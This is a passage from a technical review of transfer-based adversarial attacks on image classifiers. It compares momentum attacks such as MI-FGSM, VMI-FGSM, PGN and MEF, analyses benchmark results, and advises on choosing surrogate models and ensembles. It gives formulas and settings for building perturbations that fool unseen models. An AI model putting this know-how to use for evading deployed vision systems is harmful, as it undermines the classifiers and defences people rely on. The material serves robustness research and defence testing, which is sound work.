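A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two explanations. A researcher would make I-FGSM and MI-FGSM examples from the same images, then move every changed pixel to the perturbation limit in the direction it had already moved. Except at pixels near 0 or 255, the two perturbations would then have the same size and differ only in their signs. If MI-FGSM's advantage disappeared, size would explain it. If the advantage remained, direction would matter too. An odd number of steps is best because, with ten equal steps, many I-FGSM pixels return exactly to their original value (about a quarter if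 the signs are random) and have no direction to extend.

It would also help to run the reverse comparison, shrinking the MI-FGSM perturbation to the size of the I-FGSM one, because a few wrongly chosen signs might matter less at the full limit than at a smaller size.

Chen and colleagues came closest to this design. They attacked four ImageNet surrogates with seven optimisation methods, including plain gradient descent and a momentum version, and averaged the error rates of nine victim models. The L∞ limit was always 16. When they stopped every attack at an RMS change of 15 in one test, nearly all the methods transferred about equally well, whichever surrogate they used.

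In another test, they stopped the attacks at the same surrogate loss instead. Plain gradient descent then produced larger perturbations than momentum and transferred better. This reverses the usual order, which is hard to explain if momentum's main benefit is a better direction. When they added a loss term that rewarded larger perturbations and again stopped at the same cross-entropy, transfer improved for every method and surrogate.

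This experiment is good evidence that size is a major factor, but it does not show how much MI-FGSM would gain from direction at its usual RMS change of 12. At an RMS change of 15, nearly every pixel is close to the limit, and some attacks need many more steps than others to reach that RMS change. The update that Chen and colleagues describe also adds the gradient itself rather than its sign, so their momentum attack is closely related to MI-FGSM but not identical to it.

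I-FGSM may catch up when the attack has many more steps, because each pixel can then move far enough to reach the limit despite some reversals. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, used 100 steps of 2/255 at a limit of 16/255. From a ResNet-34 to seven other networks, the average success rate was 43.7% for PGD and 55.5% for MI-FGSM. Momentum multiplied success by 1.3, compared with 2.2 in Dong and colleagues' main table. The smaller gap fits the size explanation, but the number of steps may not be the only cause, because the models were different and Wang, Ren and colleagues used leave-one-out validation to report each attack at its best step.

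Dong and colleagues compared the momentum attack with the plain iterative attack under an L2 limit. With Inception v3 as the victim and several surrogates, the momentum attack succeeded on 89.7% of images and the plain attack on 65.3%. Each of the ten steps had an L2 length of one tenth of the limit, so a perturbation reached the full limit only if all the steps pointed the same way. The plain attack may therefore have produced smaller perturbations than the momentum attack, even though both had the same limit.

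The larger perturbations are also a drawback if the images are meant to look natural. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the network features of two sets of images and is 0 if their feature statistics match. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ResNet-34 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 20.6% to 36.8% but also raised the FID from 11.7 to 30.3.

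### Escape from poor local maxima

Dong and colleagues prefer the explanation that I-FGSM climbs greedily into poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss, and that momentum carries the image past them. In ordinary optimisation, a poor maximum is one with a low value, but that meaning doesn't fit well here because I-FGSM already fools the surrogate almost every time. Mądry and colleagues also found that the many peaks they reached from random starts were about equally high, although they looked at only a few small images.

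Dong and colleagues use "poor" in a different sense. Two networks may have similar decision boundaries overall, but one may also have small exceptional regions where it gives a wrong answer and the other does not. An image that ends in such a region fools the surrogate but fails to transfer. This picture is reasonable, but it explains little unless someone can identify the regions without first checking which images transfer. Dong and colleagues did not do this in the original experiments. They measured how similar the updates were and inferred from this that the attack had escaped such regions.

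Better optimisation alone seems to help only a little. Because MI-FGSM uses the sign function, it has no general guarantee of converging, even on a problem with a single peak. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* presents AdaMI, which replaces the sign with a scaling based on past momentum and is guaranteed to converge on concave problems. AdaMI converged faster than MI-FGSM in the paper's tests, but its success rate on Inception v3 was 38.4%, compared with 36.8% for MI-FGSM, a difference within the margin of error for 1,000 images.

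Dong and colleagues also compared finding an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate is like the training data, and an example that transfers is like a model that does well on new data. Momentum often helps models generalise, so it may also help adversarial examples transfer. The analogy correctly suggests that attacking several surrogates at once should work better, but it does not explain how momentum improves transfer when there is only one.

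### Flat maxima

More recent work has made the idea of a poor maximum measurable. When the image or the network changes slightly, the loss falls quickly at a sharp maximum but only a little at a flat one. If the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an example at a flat maximum is more likely to keep working. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that the example must also reach a high loss, because a flat region with a low loss makes a weak attack.

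*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared nine attacks, including MI-FGSM, and found that attacks tended to transfer better when the surrogate's loss varied less around their adversarial examples. The rank correlation between this variation and transfer was −0.92 on ResNet-50 and −1 on Inception v3, where the attacks with flatter maxima always transferred better. The comparison did not include plain I-FGSM, so it cannot show whether adding momentum leads to flatter maxima. Several of the other attacks are designed to find flat regions, and they may also differ from MI-FGSM in perturbation size.

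Experiments that change the flatness directly are more informative. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* ran one such test by removing the flatness term from its attack, and reports that the term improved transfer. This agrees with its theoretical result that flatness helps once the attack controls for the difference between surrogate and victim. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) shows flatter peaks for its own more transferable attack on Inception v3, but the plots cover only four images.

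How flatness helps is less clear. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) acknowledges that it has no theoretical explanation for the link. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) argues that existing methods rely too heavily on flatness around individual points and should also follow the overall direction of the perturbation.

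This evidence supports flatness as a cause of transfer, but little of it concerns momentum. A direct test would be to add the same small random changes to finished I-FGSM and MI-FGSM images, whose adversarial perturbations have equal RMS size, and compare how far the surrogate's loss falls. If it fell less for the MI-FGSM images, that would support the idea that momentum leads to flatter maxima.

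### Interactions between pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues proposed a different explanation based on how much the pixels in a perturbation depend on each other. Two changed pixels interact positively if changing both helps the attack more than the sum of their separate effects. They measured each pixel's contribution with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a player's contribution over all possible groups of other players. They argued that strong positive interactions indicate overfitting, because the perturbation relies on combinations of changes that may work only on the surrogate.

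They tested this by transferring perturbations between ResNets and DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, and found that perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. They stopped all the attacks at the same L2 norm, so this is good evidence that something other than the size of a perturbation also affects transfer. But they produced these perturbations by varying the settings of a different attack, and did not compare runs with and without momentum.

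Wang, Ren and colleagues give a proof that momentum reduces interactions in most cases. The proof applies to a revised attack that follows the average of all the gradients so far, without normalising them or taking the sign. They revised the attack because the original MI-FGSM and the plain multi-step attack produce perturbations of different sizes, which would make the comparison unfair. A later proof in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also leaves out the sign and the clipping. Those operations set the size of each pixel's change in the real attack, so neither proof shows how much of MI-FGSM's advantage comes from weaker interactions.

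## Choosing among later momentum variants

MI-FGSM is no longer the strongest attack of its kind. Most of its successors keep the running sum of gradients but compute each gradient at a different point or average several gradients before adding them. In the formulas below, xₜ is the image after t steps, mₜ is the running sum and g(x) is the gradient of the surrogate's loss at image x. Clipping works as in MI-FGSM.

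### NI-FGSM: a gradient further along the path

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, adapted a refinement of momentum that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Their attack, NI-FGSM, shifts the image provisionally along the running sum and computes the gradient there. It then takes the real step from the unshifted image:

```
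x̃ₜ   = xₜ + α · μ · mₜ
mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + g(x̃ₜ) / ‖g(x̃ₜ)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))
```

If the running sum is about to carry a pixel past a peak in the loss, the gradient at the shifted image may already point back toward the peak, while MI-FGSM's gradient changes sign only after the pixel has passed it. The gradient at the shifted image replaces the gradient at the current image, so ten steps still take ten gradient computations.

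The choice of norm matters for NI-FGSM, unlike MI-FGSM, because it sets the length of the shift. Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm, as in the formula, gives an average absolute entry of 1/150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Even if nine earlier gradients all pointed in the same direction, the shift would average only about 0.0001 levels on the 0–255 scale, and NI-FGSM would be practically the same attack as MI-FGSM. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead gives an average shift of up to 14.4 levels. The published gains are too large to come from the smaller shift, so the experiments presumably used the mean.

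In tests with 4 to 16 steps, Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM for the same number of steps. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) later reported average success rates of 48.7% for MI-FGSM and 54.0% for NI-FGSM over twelve pairs of ordinarily trained networks.

### VMI-FGSM: a correction from nearby images

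Wang and He's own attack, VMI-FGSM, corrects each gradient with information from around the previous image. At every step, it makes N copies of the current image and adds a different random amount, between −βε and βε, to each pixel value of each copy. It then computes the difference between the copies' average gradient and the image's own:

V(xₜ) = [g(xₜ + r₁) + … + g(xₜ + r_N)] / N − g(xₜ)

The next step adds this difference to its gradient before normalising:

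mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + [g(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)] / ‖g(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

The correction is zero at the first step. V, which Wang and He call the gradient variance, is a difference between gradients and can be negative.

If one pixel's gradient was +3 at the previous image and averaged −1 over the copies, V is −4. A gradient of +2 at the current image then becomes −2 after correction. The pixel's contribution to the running sum is therefore negative, like the average over the copies, even though its gradients at both images on the attack's path were positive.

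The usual settings are N = 20 and β = 1.5. At a limit of 16, the copies can differ from the current image by up to 24 levels, which is allowed because only the finished image has to stay within the limit. Each step needs 21 gradients, so ten steps need 210. The attack never uses the last correction, so skipping it reduces the total to 190. In Wang and He's tests, success still rose slowly beyond 20 samples. VMI-FGSM averaged 70.3% over the same twelve pairs, more than 21 percentage points above MI-FGSM. Adding the Nesterov shift raised the average to 74.9% without extra gradients.

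The formula printed in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark takes the correction at the current image instead of the previous one. The two copies of g(xₜ) then cancel, and the attack averages the 20 sampled gradients. Researchers who report VMI-FGSM results should state which version they ran.

### EMI-FGSM: an average along the previous direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running sum is the best direction for NI-FGSM's shift. They first tried shifting the image along only the previous gradient, which also takes one gradient per step. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, this variant had an average success rate of 56.1% against three ordinarily trained victims, compared with 47.8% for NI-FGSM and 40.9% for MI-FGSM. They called it PI-FGSM, but the PI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark is an unrelated attack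 that spreads changes over patches of the image.

EMI-FGSM extends the idea by computing gradients at several points along that direction:

x̄ᵢ = xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁

Here ḡₜ₋₁ is the average gradient from the previous step, and the coefficients cᵢ are 11 evenly spaced numbers from −7 to 7. The attack averages the 11 gradients, normalises the result and adds it to the running sum. Ten steps therefore take 110 gradients. The average success rate on the same three victims rose to 67.4%. Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried random points and points along NI-FGSM's direction, but neither worked as well.

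The printed formula doesn't normalise ḡₜ₋₁, so the distance between the points depends on the gradient's scale. If the surrogate is very confident and its gradient is tiny, all 11 points may nearly coincide. Anyone reimplementing the attack should measure the distance between points in pixel levels.

### AdaMI: a step that varies between pixels

Another group of attacks keeps MI-FGSM's gradients but replaces the sign function, which moves every pixel by the same amount. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each value's step according to the size of its past gradients. The attack's success rate averaged 61.7% over twelve pairs of ordinarily trained networks, against 58.3% for MI-FGSM.

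AdaMI, from *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, scales the steps by past values of the running sum instead. For each pixel value, it computes

```
v     = β · v + (1 − β) · m²
x_adv = clip(x_adv + (α / √t) · m / √(v + δ))
```

where t counts the steps from 1 and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The β here is a memory setting, unrelated to the one in VMI-FGSM. With β = 0, v equals m², so m/√v is just the sign of m and only the shrinking step size separates AdaMI from MI-FGSM. With a larger β, a pixel moves further when its running sum is large compared with its recent values. Because v starts at zero, the early steps can be long. With β = 0.9, for example, the first step is 3.2 times α.

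AdaMI needs one gradient per step, like MI-FGSM, but improves on it only slightly. In the paper, the average success rate over seven victim models is 29.2% for MI-FGSM and 31.3% for AdaMI, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Adding AdaMI's scaling to a stronger attack, VMI-FGSM or PGN, raised that attack's average by about half a percentage point.

### PGN and MEF: flat regions of the loss

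PGN (penalising gradient norm) and MEF (maximin expected flatness) look for adversarial images whose neighbours also have a high loss. PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, maximises the loss minus a penalty proportional to the length of its gradient, because a long gradient means that the loss changes quickly nearby. The exact gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute, so PGN estimates it from two ordinary gradients. It picks a random point x′ near the image, moves a short distance downhill to a second point x*, and uses

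(1 − δ) · g(x′) + δ · g(x*)

The difference between the two gradients measures how fast the gradient is changing, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The default of 0.5 gives a plain average of the two gradients. PGN repeats this for 20 random points per step, each within 48 levels of the current image in every pixel value, and feeds the average into MI-FGSM's running sum. Ten steps take 400 gradients. The algorithm divides the downhill move by an L1 norm, which can again cause a problem. If the code implements this as written, x′ and x* are almost identical and the penalty disappears.

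The paper also tested the penalty on I-FGSM. The two-gradient estimate raised the average success rate on four victim models from 30.1% to 39.2%. Exact second derivatives raised it only slightly more, to 40.5%, and took nearly five times as long as the estimate.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* introduces MEF. The paper argues that attacks which guard against the worst single point nearby, such as PGN, tend to jump between sharp spots, while attacks which average over the whole neighbourhood tend to settle on mediocre plateaus. In its test on 100 images, once success rates had levelled off, successive gradients had a similarity of 0.10 to 0.25 for worst-point attacks and 0.38 to 0.88 for averaging attacks. MEF combines the two approaches by searching for the nearby region with the lowest average loss and raising that average,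 and it reuses gradients between these two stages. The paper reports a success rate 4 points above PGN's with half the compute (about 200 gradients), and 8 points above with equal compute.

Researchers are still revising the definition of "flat". *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* argues that PGN can stop in a small flat area surrounded by sharp changes, and combines a penalty on gradient length with one on differences in the loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) regularises the curvature of the loss. *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) also penalises low-loss points on the path between the current image and the point the attack is heading for. None of these three attacks appears in the 2026 benchmark's gradient-based results, so they are not yet natural baselines.

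### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran 27 gradient-based attacks under one set of conditions. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the 1,000 competition images, a limit of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the finished images on 13 models:

- the ResNet-50 surrogate itself
- three other ordinarily trained convolutional networks: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3
- four ordinarily trained vision transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin
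- five defences: an adversarially trained model (AT), randomised smoothing (RS), and three methods that clean the image before classifying it (HGD, NRP and DiffPure)

The published average for each attack covers all 13 models, including the surrogate. The table also gives averages without the surrogate, recalculated from the individual scores. The gradient counts are for the original papers' default settings.

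| Attack | Gradients per image | Published average | Without the surrogate | Seven standard victims | Five defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 54.7% | 50.9% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
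| PGN | 400 | 70.6% | 68.2% | 75.7% | 57.8% |
| MEF | about 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 60.3% |

Including the surrogate in the average helps the multi-step attacks most, because they fool it almost every time. On ResNet-50, I-FGSM scored 99.6% and FGSM only 49.2%. Averaged over the 13 models, that gap adds 3.9 points to I-FGSM's score relative to FGSM's, although it has nothing to do with transfer. I-FGSM trails FGSM by 2.6 points in the published averages and by 7.0 points without the surrogate, and it does worse than FGSM on all 12 victims.

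MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM shrinks in the same way, from 8.0 points to about 4.5, though MI-FGSM still does better on 11 of the 12 victims, all except DiffPure. Such a small lead over a single-step attack makes it a weak baseline for new methods, especially since MEF is more than 42 points ahead of it.

NI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by only 1.9 points. Most of that gain comes from VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, and none from the defences. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM are close overall, but EMI-FGSM is better on the convolutional networks, while VMI-FGSM is better on ViT (31.9% against 25.2%) and PiT (47.0% against 43.1%). The defence averages understate the differences between attacks, partly because the adversarially trained model's error rate stays between 39.7% and 49.0% for all eight attacks.

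Wang and colleagues point out that several later attacks do not outperform VMI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons. Ten of the 21 attacks they list after VMI-FGSM have a lower average than it does. Some of these ten use far fewer gradients, so a lower score does not always mean a worse idea.

The ranking is almost the same at a smaller limit, except that VMI-FGSM moves slightly ahead of EMI-FGSM. In the AdaMI paper's tests at 8/255, the averages over the seven victims were 29.2% for MI-FGSM, 30.1% for NI-FGSM, 38.1% for EMI-FGSM, 39.1% for VMI-FGSM and 48.0% for PGN. However, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the adversarial images and the originals also rose, from 30.3 for MI-FGSM to 40.5 for VMI-FGSM and 56.4 for PGN. FID doesn't measure perturbation size directly, but the increase suggests that larger perturbations may explain part of the newer attacks' lead, as they do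 for MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. Recording the root-mean-square change per pixel value for every attack would help check this.

### Which attacks to run

A study of transfer between ImageNet classifiers should now include FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and either PGN or MEF. MEF gets better results, but PGN is a simpler algorithm. EMI-FGSM is a reasonable substitute for VMI-FGSM if computing time is limited and the victim models are mostly convolutional networks. NI-FGSM and AdaMI are optional because they differ so little from MI-FGSM.

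The strong attack matters most when the study tests a defence, because a model that withstands MI-FGSM may still fail against MEF. Testing with MI-FGSM alone would then make the model seem safer than it is. Computing time is rarely a good reason to leave the strong attack out. In the PGN paper, a version of I-FGSM with 20 gradients per image took 96 seconds for 1,000 images on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. At that rate, PGN's 400 gradients per image would take about half an hour.

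MEF is the strongest gradient-based attack in the benchmark, but attacks that transform the image or perturb the surrogate before computing each gradient can do better. The best of these, OPS, has a published average of 91.2%. A study that proposes a new attack of this kind needs baselines from the same family, since beating MI-FGSM or VMI-FGSM would be weak evidence of progress.

FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, the three oldest attacks, remain useful as controls because each adds one idea to the last. I-FGSM repeats the FGSM step, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, which accumulates earlier gradients. VMI-FGSM adds sampling around the image to MI-FGSM. If a new attack uses both momentum and sampling, comparing it with these baselines shows how much each contributes to its success. The three controls together take 21 gradients per image, a tenth as many as VMI-FGSM.

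The baselines also help to find bugs. Wang and He note that VMI-FGSM reduces to MI-FGSM when β = 0, so at that setting a program should produce the same images for both, apart from rounding. I-FGSM should fool an ordinary surrogate on nearly every image, and a much lower success rate suggests a mistake in the gradient or the perturbation limit.

Yin and colleagues' results support starting the I-FGSM control from the original image. With a perturbation limit of 16 and ten steps, I-FGSM transferred better than PGD on all twelve pairs of normally trained networks, averaging 30.5% against 21.7%. In the AdaMI paper's test at 8/255, the two were almost equal on Inception v3. How much a random start hurts transfer therefore varies, but there is little reason to expect it to help.

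Copying baseline scores from earlier papers is risky even when the settings look identical. For MI-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, with a perturbation limit of 16 and ten steps, Wang and He report a success rate of 43.6%, Dong and colleagues 48.8%, the PGN paper 51.0% and Yin and colleagues 54.3%. These figures span 10.7 percentage points, twice NI-FGSM's average gain over MI-FGSM in Wang and He's tests. Researchers therefore have to run every baseline themselves, on the same images and models as the attack or defence they are testing.

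## Choosing the surrogate model or models

Changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the attack. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to I-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the success rate on the vision transformer ViT from 7.5% to 14.5%. DRA, which fine-tunes the weights of the same ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images more closely, reached 75.3%. The benchmark runs such methods with MI-FGSM by default, so most of that increase presumably comes from the fine-tuned weights.

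Good surrogates tend to work well with more than one attack. Maho (2023), in *How to Choose*, tested all 2,304 surrogate-victim pairings of 48 models with each of three attacks. The success levels differed between attacks, but examples from the same models transferred well each time.

Transfer success can vary even with the surrogate's random starting weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings, and found noticeable differences in transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained each surrogate three times. On ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet, the error bars across the three runs were 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points at a perturbation limit of 16/255. A success rate from a single surrogate has this uncertainty in addition to the margin of error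 from the number of images.

### Similar architectures

Awad and colleagues made examples on small models from four families and tested them on larger models. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images, two per label, at a limit of 16. Their attack, MIG, is MI-FGSM with integrated gradients, which average the gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the current one and multiply the result by the pixel values. The table gives the accuracy of some ordinarily trained victims, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

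| Surrogate | DenseNet-201 | EfficientNet-B7 | ResNet-152 | ViT-Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (unaltered images) | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 83.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.5% | 26.0% | 17.3% | 53.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 43.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 28.9% | 60.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 34.3% | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.9% |

DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-Base were each most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on the small model from their own family. EfficientNet-B0 was also the best surrogate overall for convolutional victims. Victim accuracy on its examples was lowest, at 5.4%, for MobileNetV3, whose design borrows from EfficientNet.

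A study whose surrogate and victims are all ResNets will overstate how well an attack would do against an unknown model. Transfer between two models also depends on which one is the surrogate. In Dong and colleagues' main experiment, MI-FGSM had a 69.8% success rate when transferring from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3, compared with 48.0% in the opposite direction.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

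A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares the patches with each other. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM examples made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled the three other ordinary convolutional networks 37.4% to 57.9% of the time and the four transformers 14.5% to 28.1%.

It is less clear how well examples transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. The benchmark does not report plain MI-FGSM with ViT as the surrogate, but it includes TGR, which damps extreme gradients inside the transformer. TGR examples made on ViT fooled the convolutional networks on 57.9% to 80.3% of images, about as often as they fooled the other transformers (61.3% to 75.1%). In Awad and colleagues' tests, however, ViT-Tiny was the weakest surrogate for convolutional victims on average. The difference could be due to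 ViT-Tiny's very small size or to MIG, which is not designed for transformers. A study that makes claims about both kinds of network needs a surrogate of each kind.

### Which weights to load

An architecture such as ResNet-50 may have several sets of weights available for download. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated weights in torchvision, a widely used library of vision models, which the code selects with `weights="DEFAULT"`. They prefer these because the newer ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and are more robust.

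This makes good sense for victims, because an attack that only works on easily fooled weights is less interesting. For surrogates, the same change may reduce transfer. Torchvision's newer ResNet-50 recipe uses mixup, which blends two training images, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the true label to the others. Zhang and colleagues tested all three on ImageNette surrogates. With ordinary training, PGD at 16/255 had an average success rate of 59.1% over four victims. With augmentation, the averages were:

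| Change to the surrogate's training | Mild | Strong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cutout (blanking out part of the image) | 59.1% | 54.5% |
| Mixup | 41.2% | 25.4% |
| CutMix | 32.4% | 16.6% |
| Label smoothing | 26.5% | 19.0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by gradient similarity, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients. Training on altered data fits the surrogate to a slightly different task, so its gradients match those of an ordinarily trained victim less well. They did not test torchvision's own weights, so it is unknown how much worse those are as surrogates.

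*Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) also found that standard mixing augmentation makes transfer worse. But the same augmentation helped when the surrogate learned from another model's output probabilities instead of the usual labels, so the labels seem to be part of the problem.

A more accurate model is not necessarily a better surrogate. *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, which tested attacks on commercial services, found that pretrained surrogates were about 5% more accurate than those trained from scratch and worked better for targeted attacks, but worse for untargeted ones.

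The safest course is to use the updated weights for victims and run the baselines on both old and new surrogate weights. The study should name the exact set, such as `IMAGENET1K_V2`, because `DEFAULT` can refer to different weights in different library versions. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) is a good example because it lists the source of the weights for all 16 networks.

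### Three ways to combine surrogates

An attacker can also use several surrogates at once, hoping that an image that fools all of them will also fool the victim. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining the surrogates. Model k in the ensemble has weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1.

- **Averaging logits:** add up wₖ times each model's logits, apply the softmax to the result and compute one cross-entropy loss.
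- **Averaging probabilities:** apply the softmax to each model separately, average the probabilities and take the negative logarithm of the true label's average.
- **Averaging losses:** compute each model's loss separately and average the losses.

The attack then proceeds as usual with the gradient of the combined loss. The three methods can move the same pixel in different directions, as a case with two models and two labels shows. Model A is still right and gives the true label a probability of 0.8. Model B is already wrong and gives it 0.1. For each model, call the true label's logit minus the other label's logit the lead. Raising pixel 1 or pixel 2 by one level changes the leads as follows, and the last three rows give the gradient of the combined loss with equal weights:

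| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in model A's lead | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change in model B's lead | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Gradient with averaged logits | +0.0030 | −0.0030 |
| Gradient with averaged probabilities | +0.0033 | +0.0006 |
| Gradient with averaged losses | −0.0060 | −0.0115 |

FGSM would raise pixel 1 and lower pixel 2 with averaged logits, raise both with averaged probabilities and lower both with averaged losses.

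This happens because the methods weight the two models differently. If p is a model's probability for the true label, averaging losses weights the effect on that model's lead by 1 − p, which is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. The attack therefore works mostly on model B, which it has already fooled. Averaging probabilities weights the effect by p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for A and 0.09 for B, so A counts more. Averaging logits weights both leads equally.

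Logit averaging gives more influence to models whose logits are on a larger scale, which is a weakness. Dong and colleagues preferred logit averaging because logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between a model's predictions.

Two checks catch most bugs in ensemble code. First, an ensemble of two copies of the same network should give the same images as that network alone, apart from rounding, whichever output the code averages. Second, the surrogates must all take pixels on the same scale. Awad and colleagues ensured this by adding a rescaling layer to the TensorFlow models that lacked one.

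### Dong's hold-out test

Dong and colleagues took their four ordinarily trained networks, held one out as the victim and attacked the other three together with equal weights. The limit was 16, with ten steps. These are the MI-FGSM success rates on the held-out network, next to the best result from any single surrogate in their main experiment:

| Victim | Best single surrogate | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
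|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaging the logits of three surrogates beat the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 percentage points. It also gave the best result on every victim for FGSM and I-FGSM. ResNet-152 was the hardest victim to fool, probably because the other three networks all belong to the Inception family.

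The ensemble also reversed the order of FGSM and I-FGSM. FGSM had the higher average with single surrogates, but with three surrogates and averaged logits, I-FGSM averaged 57.8% and FGSM 40.1%, and I-FGSM had the higher score on all four victims. We would expect this if I-FGSM overfits to a single network, since a perturbation that suits only one surrogate has little effect on the combined loss. A study that uses only ensembles would not show that I-FGSM can do worse than FGSM.

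### The winning competition entry

For the untargeted track of the 2017 competition, Dong and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on a weighted average of the logits of eight surrogates, using ten steps and μ = 1. The surrogates were the four ordinary networks and four adversarially trained ones. Seven had a weight of 1/7.25 each (about 14%), and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a weight of 0.25/7.25 (about 3%).

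Their targeted entry used different surrogates depending on the perturbation limit. For limits below 8, it attacked an ordinary Inception v3 (weight 1/3) and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (weight 2/3) for 40 steps. For larger limits, it attacked five networks, four of them adversarially trained, for 20 steps.

These choices suit a contest against unknown defences but are a poor default for a study. If one of the eight networks is also a victim model, or a defence is built on one of them, that part of the test is no longer black-box.

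### Four surrogates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together. Their basic ensemble attack, which appears to average probabilities, transferred to transformers far better than MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone:

| Surrogates | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Four convolutional networks | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

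The average over the four transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. This takes about 40 gradients per image, four for each of ten steps. VMI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone uses 210 gradients per image and averages 46.7%. Adding surrogates can therefore be a better use of computing time than computing more gradients from one network, although MEF reaches 81.6% with a single surrogate and about 200 gradients.

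The ensemble's published average, 66.8%, also includes the four surrogates, with success rates of at least 99.4%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust the surrogates' weighting or gradients during the attack outperform equal weighting, but their own results give this little support. AdaEA, SVRE, SMER and CWA, which take this kind of approach, have published averages of 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. MBA does better, at 74.1%, by sampling many versions of a network's weights after a single round of fine-tuning. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, 2025) similarly replaces separate surrogates with copies of one model saved at different points in its training.

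Adding surrogates is not enough to make targeted attacks succeed. In the benchmark's targeted test, the basic ensemble attack made each of the four transformers predict the chosen label on at most 0.9% of images.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

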